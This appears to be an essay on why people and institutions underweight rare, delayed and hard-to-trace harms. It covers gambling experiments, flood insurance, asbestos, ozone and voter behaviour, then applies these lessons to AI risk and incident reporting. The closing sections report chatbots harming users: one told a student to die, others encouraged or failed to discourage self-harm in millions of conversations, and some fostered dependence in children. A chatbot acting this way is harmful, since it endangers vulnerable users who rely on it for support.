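Pooling records from many similar systems makes it easier to learn from rare failures. If a country has 1,000 chemical plants, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a serious accident, it would average about ten accidents a year. An inspector who sees all the reports can learn from them, even though most plant managers will never have an accident. Pooling doesn't work for a failure that could happen only once, or that would affect every system at the same time.

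Technical change makes quiet periods even less informative, because the calculation assumes that the risk stays the same. By the end of November 2026, ChatGPT had been available to the public for four years. Even if AI systems had not changed in that time, four years without a catastrophe would rule out only yearly risks above about 53 percent. But the systems changed greatly, so the early years are weak evidence about the danger from the latest models.

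### Too few cases or too little weight

Researchers have argued for two decades about why people who learn from experience give rare events so little weight. In 2006, Craig Fox and Liat Hadar proposed that the students in the original experiment had drawn so few outcomes that many had hardly encountered the rare event, and that they chose sensibly given what they had seen. On this view, people might even give too much weight to the frequency they observed and still appear to neglect the true probability, because the observed frequency was so low.

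Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, tested this with 121 students in the Boston area by letting them see every possible outcome. In one version of the task, the first box held 100 balls, of which ten were worth $40 and the rest nothing. The second box offered a good chance of a smaller prize, which the researchers adjusted until each student found the two boxes about equally attractive. Some students read these odds. Others drew every ball from both boxes, one at a time, with pencil and paper to keep count. Across this and a similar version, 56 percent of those who read the odds chose the box with the rare large prize, against 38 percent of those who drew the balls. Small samples can't explain this difference, because the students who drew the balls saw all of them.

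In the second experiment, 24 students chose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15 percent chance of losing 20. The two options were equally bad on average, and the students saw both results after every round. They took the gamble 74 percent of the time. During the second half, they also estimated the chance of the large loss. Their average estimate was 27 percent, although the loss had come up in about 16 percent of rounds. The experiment was small, but it is a clear case of people believing a danger is greater than it is and still not acting on that belief.

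Later work has mostly supported Fox and Hadar on the main cause but has not settled the matter. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018) combined the raw data from dozens of experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Choices from description and from experience differed by 9.7 percentage points on average. The difference was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and almost disappeared when both options were risky. In about a third of the trials where people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. In 89 percent of those trials, they followed the incomplete evidence they had and picked the option that had paid better in their own sample.

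Wulff and colleagues concluded that small samples were the largest cause of the gap. But they also found a gap in trials where people's experience had closely matched the true odds, which suggests that something else contributes. In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020) compared four possible causes in a single experiment: unrepresentative samples, attitudes to unknown odds, the way people receive the information, and memory. Only unrepresentative samples produced a significant gap on their own. Their statistical modelling also suggested that people generally overweight rare events even when they learn about them by sampling, provided the sample is accurate.

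The disagreement matters for policy because a public record of failures from many places would do much to correct people if they simply lack cases. If they also discount cases they know about, the record may do less, and it could even backfire. In *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015) had 89 students at the University of Essex make 200 choices on a grid with a safe area and a risky one. A button in the risky area usually cost 1 penny but had a 1 in 200 chance of costing 200 pence, while a button in the safe area usually cost 2 pence. All the students could see these odds throughout. Some also received regular summaries of the latest outcomes of all 130 buttons in each area. These students chose the risky area 34 percent more often than students who saw only their own results.

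Most of the summaries would have shown at most one large loss among 130 risky buttons, with a penny saved on each of the others. The students had full information about how often large losses occurred, but they seem to have noticed mainly that such losses were rare. A company could have a similar effect on readers by publishing a long, accurate list of uneventful AI deployments.

### Floods and pandemics

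Flood insurance in the United States is a good test outside the laboratory. Homeowners can look up their risk on official flood maps displayed in their communities and, in many places, in decades of flood records. They decide each year whether to buy a policy. The federal government sets the premiums and does not raise the premium on a house because the house has flooded. If people relied on the maps and records, one more flood should hardly change how many of them buy insurance.

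*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) compared flood insurance records with 18 years of floods serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. The share of people with a policy jumped after a flood, peaked at 9 percent above its earlier level, and then declined steadily until there was no detectable effect after nine years. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, the increase was about a third as large and lasted six years. Viewers reacted just as strongly when the flooded community had a different flood history from their own, so many of them were probably responding to the news coverage without considering whether it was relevant to their own homes.

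Residents may forget about a flood, or they may move away and sell to people who never saw it. Gallagher could not separate the two explanations because the records did not follow individual households, but insurance coverage returned to its old level faster in growing communities. Government departments and AI companies also lose firsthand memory of failures when experienced staff leave. Some of the initial jump in coverage may have had little to do with fear, since some households must keep flood insurance after accepting federal disaster aid.

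The people who dropped their policies may not have been making a mistake. Most premiums were 30 to 40 percent above the expected damage, and some homeowners may have bought too much cover just after a flood. But if the risk had not changed, as Gallagher assumes, a response that rose and then faded cannot have matched it the whole time. One remedy would be to sell policies that last several years or renew automatically, so that people who bought cover after a flood would stay insured as their memory of it faded.

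The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger shock. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, and the pandemic disrupted almost everyone's life. Preparation for the next pandemic has still lagged. The White House proposed a $65 billion preparedness plan in September 2021 and asked for about $82 billion over five years in its next budget, but Congress did not provide the money. WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparedness needed roughly $10 billion a year in extra international funding. A fund set up in 2022 to help fill the gap raised about $2 billion in its first round of contributions.

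In May 2025 WHO's member states adopted a pandemic agreement but postponed deciding how to share virus samples and the vaccines made from them, and countries could not sign the agreement until that was settled. Three months later the US health department cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, the type that had reached the public fastest during the pandemic.

Societies can fail to learn even from disasters they remember. Hardly anyone has forgotten the COVID-19 pandemic, but people drew opposite lessons from it. Some concluded that governments had prepared too little, while others came to distrust vaccines and public health agencies. Several similar pandemics might show who was right, but one isn't enough to settle the disagreement.

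A rare outbreak can also teach a lasting lesson. In 2015, the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people in South Korea. The country then changed its rules so that officials could approve diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency, and in early February 2020 they used that power to approve its first COVID-19 test. Because officials had written the lesson into a rule while they still remembered the outbreak, the approval five years later depended little on whether the public remembered it.

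### When a near miss looks like a success

Near misses could make up for the shortage of disasters, because they are usually more common and do much less harm, but people often take them as evidence of safety. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission. Participants gave similar ratings to a manager whose mission had succeeded and one whose mission had escaped failure by luck. They rated a manager whose mission had failed quite differently, even though that manager could have made the same decisions as the lucky one.

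In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. In one of these experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave both groups the same failure data, and the near-miss group read just one additional paragraph. The participants felt safer about the same probability of failure, without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely. Similarly, Barron and Ursino's students kept gambling even though they overestimated the likelihood of a loss.

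A near miss can also frighten people, depending on how they interpret it. Dillon's *Close encounters* gives the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because of where some trees happen to stand. The owner may conclude that the house is safe, or that it was nearly destroyed. Dillon calls the event a "resilient" near miss in the first case and a "vulnerable" one in the second, and finds that people who see it as resilient are less likely to prepare for the next hazard. According to Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin found both reactions in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that professional risk experts also took fewer precautions after near misses.

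Many of these experiments used imagined situations, and real behaviour has sometimes been more sensible. In 1996 some residents of South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that this wasted trip had little influence on whether people evacuated for Hurricane Fran later that year.

Surviving a near miss is at best weak evidence that a system can withstand the strain. If each of ten near misses had a 10 percent chance of becoming a disaster, a system would still have a 35 percent chance of surviving all ten. For example, pieces of insulating foam had broken off the space shuttle's fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster, and NASA managers came to treat the problem as routine maintenance. In January 2003, a piece of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on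 its return, killing all seven crew members.

Organisations can get better at noticing near misses. A later study found that NASA staff recognised more of them when leaders put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. Airlines have also learned from near misses, but selectively. Georgetown University reports that Peter Madsen and colleagues studied data from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines learned from a near miss when it was of a recognised type that had already caused accidents. That is discouraging for new kinds of AI failure, which by definition have not yet caused accidents. Systems for reporting near misses would have to collect events that nobody yet considers dangerous.

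### Could warnings cause too much fear?

The same experiments provide an argument against alarming people about AI. People tend to overweight rare events that they know only from descriptions, and nobody has experienced a catastrophic loss of control of AI. In a 1979 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80 percent of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000, although the average loss is the same. By analogy, a voter who hears that AI has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe might support precautions that cost far more than the expected harm.

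This is a reasonable worry about first reactions, but experience can reverse them quickly. Erev describes an experiment in which participants knew they were choosing between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. Before they saw any results, they chose the certain loss 51 percent of the time. After five rounds in which they saw what each option had paid, they took the gamble 65 percent of the time, as if they believed that "it won't happen to me". *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) likewise reports that experience still affects choices when people also have a description of the options. Elke Weber, who helped run the 2004 experiment, has used the same idea to explain weak concern about climate change.

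AI users get a lot of this kind of experience. Someone who has asked a chatbot for help every day for a year has seen hundreds of results, nearly all of them harmless. This gives them very little evidence about whether a much more powerful system could escape human control. Many people may still find it reassuring, although the gambling experiments can't show how far confidence in one kind of AI carries over to another.

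The analogy with described gambles is also imperfect, because participants were told the correct probabilities. Warnings about AI come with disputed probabilities or none, so listeners can either dismiss the risk or exaggerate it. Kahneman and Tversky cautioned, in a passage that Yechiam and colleagues quote, that people either ignore or overweight highly unlikely events. Kahneman and Tversky's theory does not predict which response a given warning will produce.

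Excessive fear is most likely when people make a single decision about a danger they have just heard described and have little experience of. Yechiam and colleagues cite evidence that adding a description has more effect on people with little experience. Examples would include a legislator voting on an AI bill after a dramatic hearing or a member of the public answering a survey. Complacency is more likely when people face the same choice repeatedly, gain something each time they take the risk, and almost never see the harm. AI developers face such a choice when they decide before each release whether to spend another month on safety tests. If earlier models caused no disaster, skipping the extra month will seem right every time. A visible failure may make both groups more cautious for a while, but judging by the flood insurance records, much of the effect could be gone within a few years.

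Fear in one group does not offset complacency in another. Frightened voters could demand strict rules for fairly harmless products while engineers at a leading company drop a check that has never found a problem. People can also move from one group to the other. An official who takes a job because of warnings about AI may examine every model closely at first. After approving 50 models without incident, the official will have had the kind of experience that led students in these experiments to take more risk.

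## Why delayed harms draw weak responses

People can learn very little from even a common harm if it takes decades to appear. In May 2000, the family of a British surgeon won £1.15 million for the surgeon's death at 47 from mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen caused mainly by asbestos. The surgeon had breathed in dust from damaged pipe insulation in tunnels under a London hospital while training there between 1966 and 1973, so the compensation came 27 years after the exposure ended.

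Delay weakens the response to a harm in three ways. People give less weight to harm far in the future. Evidence about a product arrives only after people have used it for years, and by then the product has often changed. And the ministers and managers who pay for prevention may have left their jobs before it has visible benefits. Solving one of these problems can leave the others in place. For example, a regulator who cares about harm in 2060 may still lack evidence about what will cause it, and an official with strong evidence may still lose votes by acting on it.

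### Asbestos

Canadian miners began extracting white asbestos in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers were making more than 100 products from it. The first warnings came in the same period, according to Gee and Greenberg in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that were clearly injuring workers. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles. Deane also wrote that statistics comparing workers' deaths or health with other people's would be convincing proof of the danger, but she thought it practically impossible to gather them for a single factory in the time inspectors had.

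A year later the London doctor Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old man with lung disease who had spent ten years in the carding room of an asbestos factory. The man said he was the only survivor of ten people who had worked there, and that the others had died at about 30. In 1906 Murray told this story to a government inquiry into compensation for industrial diseases. He added that he had only the patient's word for it, and that factories were now said to take more care over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list. Checking the story would have meant finding out what had happened to nine people from one room, but nobody tried. In the same year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, and the report also had little effect.

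The British government ordered a proper health study of asbestos workers only in the late 1920s, after doctors in two factory towns had reported a series of cases. Merewether and Price examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of them and in 66 percent of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. These figures were probably too low, because the study excluded former workers, including those who had left through illness. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust. The rules did not cover people who installed or handled finished asbestos products, and they had led to only two prosecutions by 1968.

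The cancers came to light later because they took longer to develop, typically 20 to 25 years for lung cancer and about 40 for mesothelioma. In 1953 Turner Brothers, which ran a large asbestos factory in Rochdale, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers. Doll found that those exposed for 20 years or more had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and he published this in 1955 although the company's directors tried to suppress it. In 1960 doctors in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma and traced all but two to asbestos. Some of the patients had been exposed only by playing on waste dumps as children. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, but Britain did not ban all forms of asbestos until 1999.

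| Period | Evidence at the time | What would have settled more | Who gained from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1898–1906 | Inspectors' warnings, Murray's patient, the French deaths | Tracing past workers at a few factories and comparing their death rates | Manufacturers, who did not have to compensate sick workers |
| 1930–31 | Asbestosis in most long-serving workers | Following workers after they left, and studying people who installed asbestos | Businesses that used asbestos outside the regulated processes |
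| 1955 | Doll's findings on lung cancer | Larger studies that separated the effects of asbestos and smoking | Turner Brothers, whose profits had risen strongly since 1947 |
| 1960–65 | Mesothelioma after exposures of only months | Very little, since most experts now agreed on the cause | Turner Brothers, whose profits peaked in 1965, and cartels that held back substitutes |

Latency explains the delay in regulating asbestos before 1960 better than the delay afterwards. From the mid-1960s regulators knew enough to act, and the obstacles were mainly money, jobs and weak enforcement. But latency still helped the industry, because most claims came decades later. Turner Brothers made almost £9 million in 1965. In 1994 it agreed to pay up to £1 billion in claims, by which time most of its 1965 managers would have retired. A Dutch study estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965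 instead of 1993, it would have had about 34,000 fewer victims out of the roughly 52,600 expected between 1969 and 2030.

The British government acted faster on asbestos once the public could see an individual victim. In 1982 a television documentary told the story of Alice Jefferson, who had developed mesothelioma at 47 after a few months' work at an asbestos plant. Doll, whose statistics had done much to establish the danger, criticised the programme as emotional and unscientific. But the government responded by carrying out the recommendations an inquiry had made three years earlier, and it tightened the dust limits in 1984.

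Asbestos also insulated boilers and protected buildings from fire, and in 1967 the British medical journal *The Lancet* argued that it could save more lives than it endangered. Gee and Greenberg reply that substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, and that many American oil refineries had used mineral wool in the 1940s and 1950s. Their case against waiting is strong for asbestos, but one disaster chosen in hindsight can't show how many early warnings are false alarms.

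### No evidence of harm and evidence of no harm

Murray told the 1906 inquiry that factories had become less dusty, suggesting that the danger had mostly passed. Nobody could yet have had evidence that the newer conditions were killing people, because workers who had started under them had not had time to fall ill. Gee and Greenberg call this an early example of mistaking "no evidence of harm" for evidence that there is no harm.

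A study that finds no harm is evidence of safety only if it would probably have found the harm had it existed. Merewether and Price found no asbestosis among workers with less than four years' service, but two-thirds of those who stayed for 20 years developed the disease. If they had examined only the newer workers, they would have reported a healthy workforce. That result should not have changed anyone's opinion, because they would have got the same one if asbestos had been harmless. A year without symptoms during a disease's latent period is therefore not evidence of safety, whereas a year without a rare disaster is at least weak evidence that the risk is low.

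Technical progress makes the problem worse. Asbestos factories gradually became less dusty, so whenever disease appeared, companies could attribute it to conditions that no longer existed. Finding out whether the new conditions also caused disease would take another 20 to 40 years, and by then they would have changed too. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". In 1965, for example, researchers who had studied workers from the regulated parts of the Rochdale factory suggested that the special dangers of the work might have disappeared completely. It was too early to know, and people who handled asbestos outside those areas were still breathing much more dust.

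Survivors can also make a hazard look safer than it is. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to retired colleagues who had spent 20 or 30 years there and still came to the annual pensioners' party. They were overlooking the colleagues who had died from the exposure, a mistake Deane had described in 1898.

AI products change much faster than asbestos factories did. A ten-year study of whether coding assistants erode programmers' skills would cover assistants that almost nobody still used by the time it ended, and an AI company could always reply that its current product was different. The company might be right, as cleaner factories were safer than dusty ones. But ten years of data on old products would not show whether the new one was safer, which is a good reason to start collecting data early and to look for signs that appear before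 the final harm.

### Voters and prevention

Even with good evidence, an official may see little advantage in prevention. The European Environment Agency notes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and often short-term, while the costs of failing to act are usually longer-term and harder to assign to anyone.

The best-known evidence on how voters respond comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compared federal disaster spending in American counties with votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending included payments to farmers for ruined crops, and preparedness spending included flood defences and earthquake planning. The study compared changes in each county's vote with changes in spending there, accounting for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election.

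Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. If the party raised relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person, it could expect to gain about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, yet the researchers estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average for past projects, so extra spending would probably have achieved somewhat less, but even if the estimate is much too high, preparedness would still have prevented more damage than it cost.

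Healy and Malhotra examined why voters do not reward spending on disaster preparedness. They found more support for the idea that voters reward benefits they receive personally than for the idea that delay is to blame, although a flood wall may not be needed until long after the president who funded it has left office. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but grants for public purposes such as clearing debris did not. Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when they started and finished within one presidential term, and spending in the year before an election did not have a noticeably different effect from spending over three years.

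These tests don't completely rule out delay. A flood wall finished before an election may not face a serious flood for another decade, so voters still can't see its benefit. And because only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, the study provides little evidence about whether voters would reward prevention that benefited them personally.

A more basic criticism is that election results don't reveal what people want. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors, some of whom had raised disaster spending, which meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating about three times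 as much as spending more on relief.

People might not vote the way they answer surveys, so Gilens and colleagues also looked for state ballot measures that dealt only with disaster preparedness. They found 12 between 1990 and 2022, 11 of which legislatures had put to voters at general elections. Voters approved 82 percent of those 11, compared with 75 percent of all such measures over a similar period. But some of these votes followed a disaster. California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans. Experts had called California's levees a "ticking time bomb" months before the storm.

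The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while levee repairs attract little coverage. Politicians may also misread the public. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found that Americans were as interested in preparedness as in relief, but state legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief.

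If the problem is mostly a lack of information, officials could reduce it by making prevention more visible. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million through Project Impact, a programme that involved local businesses and community leaders. In the next presidential election, the Democrats, who then held the White House, did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere, relative to the previous election. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme had reportedly helped to limit the damage.

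### Distant risks and worry

It is reasonable to discount the future to some extent. If money can earn 5 percent a year, preventing $100 of damage 40 years from now is worth about $14 today. A constant yearly discount at least lets people make a plan and keep to it.

People often discount the future inconsistently. The importance they give a cost or benefit drops steeply if it is delayed from now to next year, but much less if it is delayed from five years away to six. Suppose someone divides the importance of a future cost or benefit by 1 + 0.25*t*, where *t* is the number of years away. A precaution that costs $85 today and prevents $100 of harm a year later looks like a bad deal, because the $100 counts as only $80. If the cost is five years away and the harm six, the same precaution looks worthwhile, because the cost counts as about $38 and the benefit as $40. This person will sincerely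 plan to take the precaution in five years, but will put it off again when the time comes.

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), the psychologist Elke Weber argued that this pattern describes the problem without really explaining it. Her explanation for weak concern about global warming is that people act on a danger mainly when it worries them, and they worry mainly about things they have experienced or can picture concretely. They tend to think of distant events abstractly, which arouses little feeling, while the sacrifices needed to prevent those events are immediate and easy to imagine. Climate scientists worry more, partly because some have seen the changes in the Arctic themselves and partly because their training has taught them to trust statistics.

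One remedy would be to make distant harms more vivid, but Weber warned that this could have side effects. She described a "finite pool of worry", in which greater concern about one danger reduces concern about others. In an experiment with Argentine farmers, a forecast of bad weather increased their worry about the climate and reduced their worry about politics, although the political situation had not changed. She also described a "single action bias", the tendency to take one precaution and then stop. Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance. That may have been sensible, since one form of protection reduces the need for another. But the same bias could affect AI policy, where a government might pass one modest law after a frightening report and feel that it had dealt with the problem.

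Later evidence for the finite pool of worry has been mixed. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, 2023) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural test. As attention to the pandemic rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not.

The same question arises in AI policy, where people dispute whether talk of human extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group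 read no headlines.

The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones even after reading about existential threats. This fits Weber's account of distant dangers, but participants may also have reasonably judged that such a catastrophe was unlikely within the ten years the question covered.

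These results count against the idea that one kind of worry simply drives out the other. But they provide less evidence about institutions, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Sisco and colleagues found that attention shifted while worry did not, which suggests that this concern is fair.

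### Ozone and the counterexample

Governments can act before most of a delayed harm has appeared, as they did to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. They said losing a tenth of the ozone could cause up to 80,000 extra skin cancer cases a year in the United States alone. Chemical companies disputed the science, and one trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents.

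Even so, consumers began boycotting sprays that contained CFCs, and SC Johnson and other makers of household products switched propellants and advertised the change. Almost every American company had already switched by the time American regulators banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978, according to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. Researchers did not have reliable measurements of a worldwide decline in ozone until the mid-1980s, so this early action rested on a prediction.

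A visible shock helped bring about the international treaty. In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, and pictures of the "ozone hole" soon spread around the world. The scientists blamed CFCs before anyone had proved the connection. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. It committed them to cutting certain CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998, according to the US EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

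CFCs took about ten years on average to get from the factory to the upper atmosphere and affect the ozone there. Mégie (2006), in *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change*, calculated that the trends scientists saw in the mid-1980s reflected only emissions from before 1970, which were less than a quarter of the total by then, so most of the damage was still to come. But scientists could measure the ozone itself and did not have to wait for skin cancers, whereas people mostly learned of the danger of asbestos from the illnesses and deaths of workers.

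The low cost of switching also helped. Spray cans without CFCs were cheaper, and in 1987 an expert group estimated that replacement chemicals for other uses would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which sold for less than $2 a kilogram. SC Johnson sold polish and other household products, so it could change the propellant and keep its customers, whereas an asbestos company had to defend asbestos itself. Nearly all the countries that produced CFCs signed the treaty, and its trade restrictions put pressure on the rest. Governments could start with modest limits and tighten them later. In 1990 they set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, and in 1992 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

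Even this success came late. Keeping chlorine in the upper atmosphere below a critical level required an 80 percent cut in emissions, so Mégie called the original treaty "half a solution". He estimated that halving production around 1978, and again about ten years later, would have avoided the ozone hole. This would have raised the total cost of replacing CFCs by about 13 percent if future costs are discounted at 5 percent a year, or about 3 percent if they are discounted at 2 percent.

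Luck also played a part. Antarctic stations had recorded unusually low ozone in 1981, but their scientists did not publish the readings at the time, and the Japanese researchers who first reported the seasonal loss in 1984 did not recognise its importance. Joe Farman, one of the scientists who raised the alarm in 1985, credited the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement" in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*.

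Governments dealing with AI have some of the same advantages, since a few companies build the most powerful systems. But those companies can't switch to a cheap alternative that does the same work without the risks. Researchers also have no single measurement that tracks the danger of losing control of AI as directly as ozone readings tracked the damage from CFCs.

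## Harms that are hard to trace to AI

Doctors could trace mesothelioma to asbestos once the cases appeared, because few people get that cancer any other way. Lung cancer was harder to trace, since many asbestos workers also smoked. Many harms from AI will be hard to trace for the same reason. An AI system may be one of several reasons why a bank refuses someone a loan or a teenager becomes depressed. Such harms can be common and quick, but nobody will correct the system if the people who could fix it don't learn that it was involved.

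### From a harm to a public record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database of AI incidents. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as a failure of AI, and make a record that survives. The record has to reach a person willing to report it, the people or software running the database have to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

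The losses at each filter multiply. If half of all harms passed each of four filters, about 6 percent would remain (0.5⁴), and with six filters, less than 2 percent would. Nobody knows the real rates, but they surely differ between kinds of harm, and these differences may mislead people more than the overall loss does. A harm with a 90 percent chance of passing each of six filters is about 34 times as likely to enter the database as one with a 50 percent chance. If the database held equal numbers of both, the second kind would be about 34 times as common in the world.

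Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to include a shocking answer from an American chatbot that goes viral, or a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. At the other extreme, they imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, and no journalist covers it. Someone eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

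Companies could report more of these harms themselves, but few laws require them to do so publicly. One exception is the requirement that companies registered with the US securities regulator warn investors about important risks. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half the cases, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

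In their filings, companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but for only 2 percent of incidents that harmed society broadly, for example through disinformation or the concentration of power. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. The filings of Google's parent company covered the type of risk in the chatbot case but not in the Turkish one.

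These omissions don't show that companies broke the law, because the filings exist to protect investors and a harm to the public may cost the company nothing. Disclosure has also improved quickly. The share of incidents missing from the filings fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But disclosure of harms to society at large has hardly improved, and companies have left out 96 percent of these harms since the start of 2024.

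### What incident collections can show

Two of the best-known public collections of AI incidents choose their entries differently. Volunteers send news articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses software to sort news reports for its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. By October 2026 the monitor listed about 18,500 incidents and "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. Entries for one day that month included a hacker who had used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites, a man arrested for using AI to cheat in Brazil's bar exam, and local opposition to a planned data centre in Canada. The total is a poor measure of danger because it counts these equally.

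Changes in the totals can mislead too. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported that the AI Incident Database had added 108 entries in the three months to January 2026. The next roundup reported 109, and the one for May to July reported 148. That increase of about a third may partly reflect a search for older incidents. Atherton, an editor of the database, had been looking for incidents in Kosovo that foreign media had missed, and at least 15 of the 148 entries came from there. Another entry concerned a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Atherton warns against treating these clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Kosovo has fewer than two million people, so similar searches elsewhere would probably find many more incidents.

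Media interest can raise or lower the number of reported AI incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on AI insurance, says that journalists report more incidents when AI is in the news, but may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that under-reporting is the larger problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, got its largest block of records from a single research site, and notes that people seldom report safeguards that worked.

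*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD monitor. The most common specific harm was sexualisation, typically through fake images, with 316 incidents, while compulsive use accounted for only 79. The researchers caution that this ranking reflects what becomes public. A fake nude image can bring in the police and the press, whereas dependence on a chatbot develops in private and rarely produces a single event to report. A chatbot could follow its rules in every reply and still make a child dependent on it over several weeks. The researchers also recorded which failures accompanied which harms, but they do not claim that the failures caused the harms.

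Even a complete count of incidents would need a comparison with how much people use the technology. Mengesha and colleagues made this comparison for two harms in the United States:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes of autonomous vehicles | 537 | 1,021 |
| Estimated miles driven | 57 million | 187 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| Estimated chatbot conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
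| Estimated number in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of these conversations | 60% | 33% |

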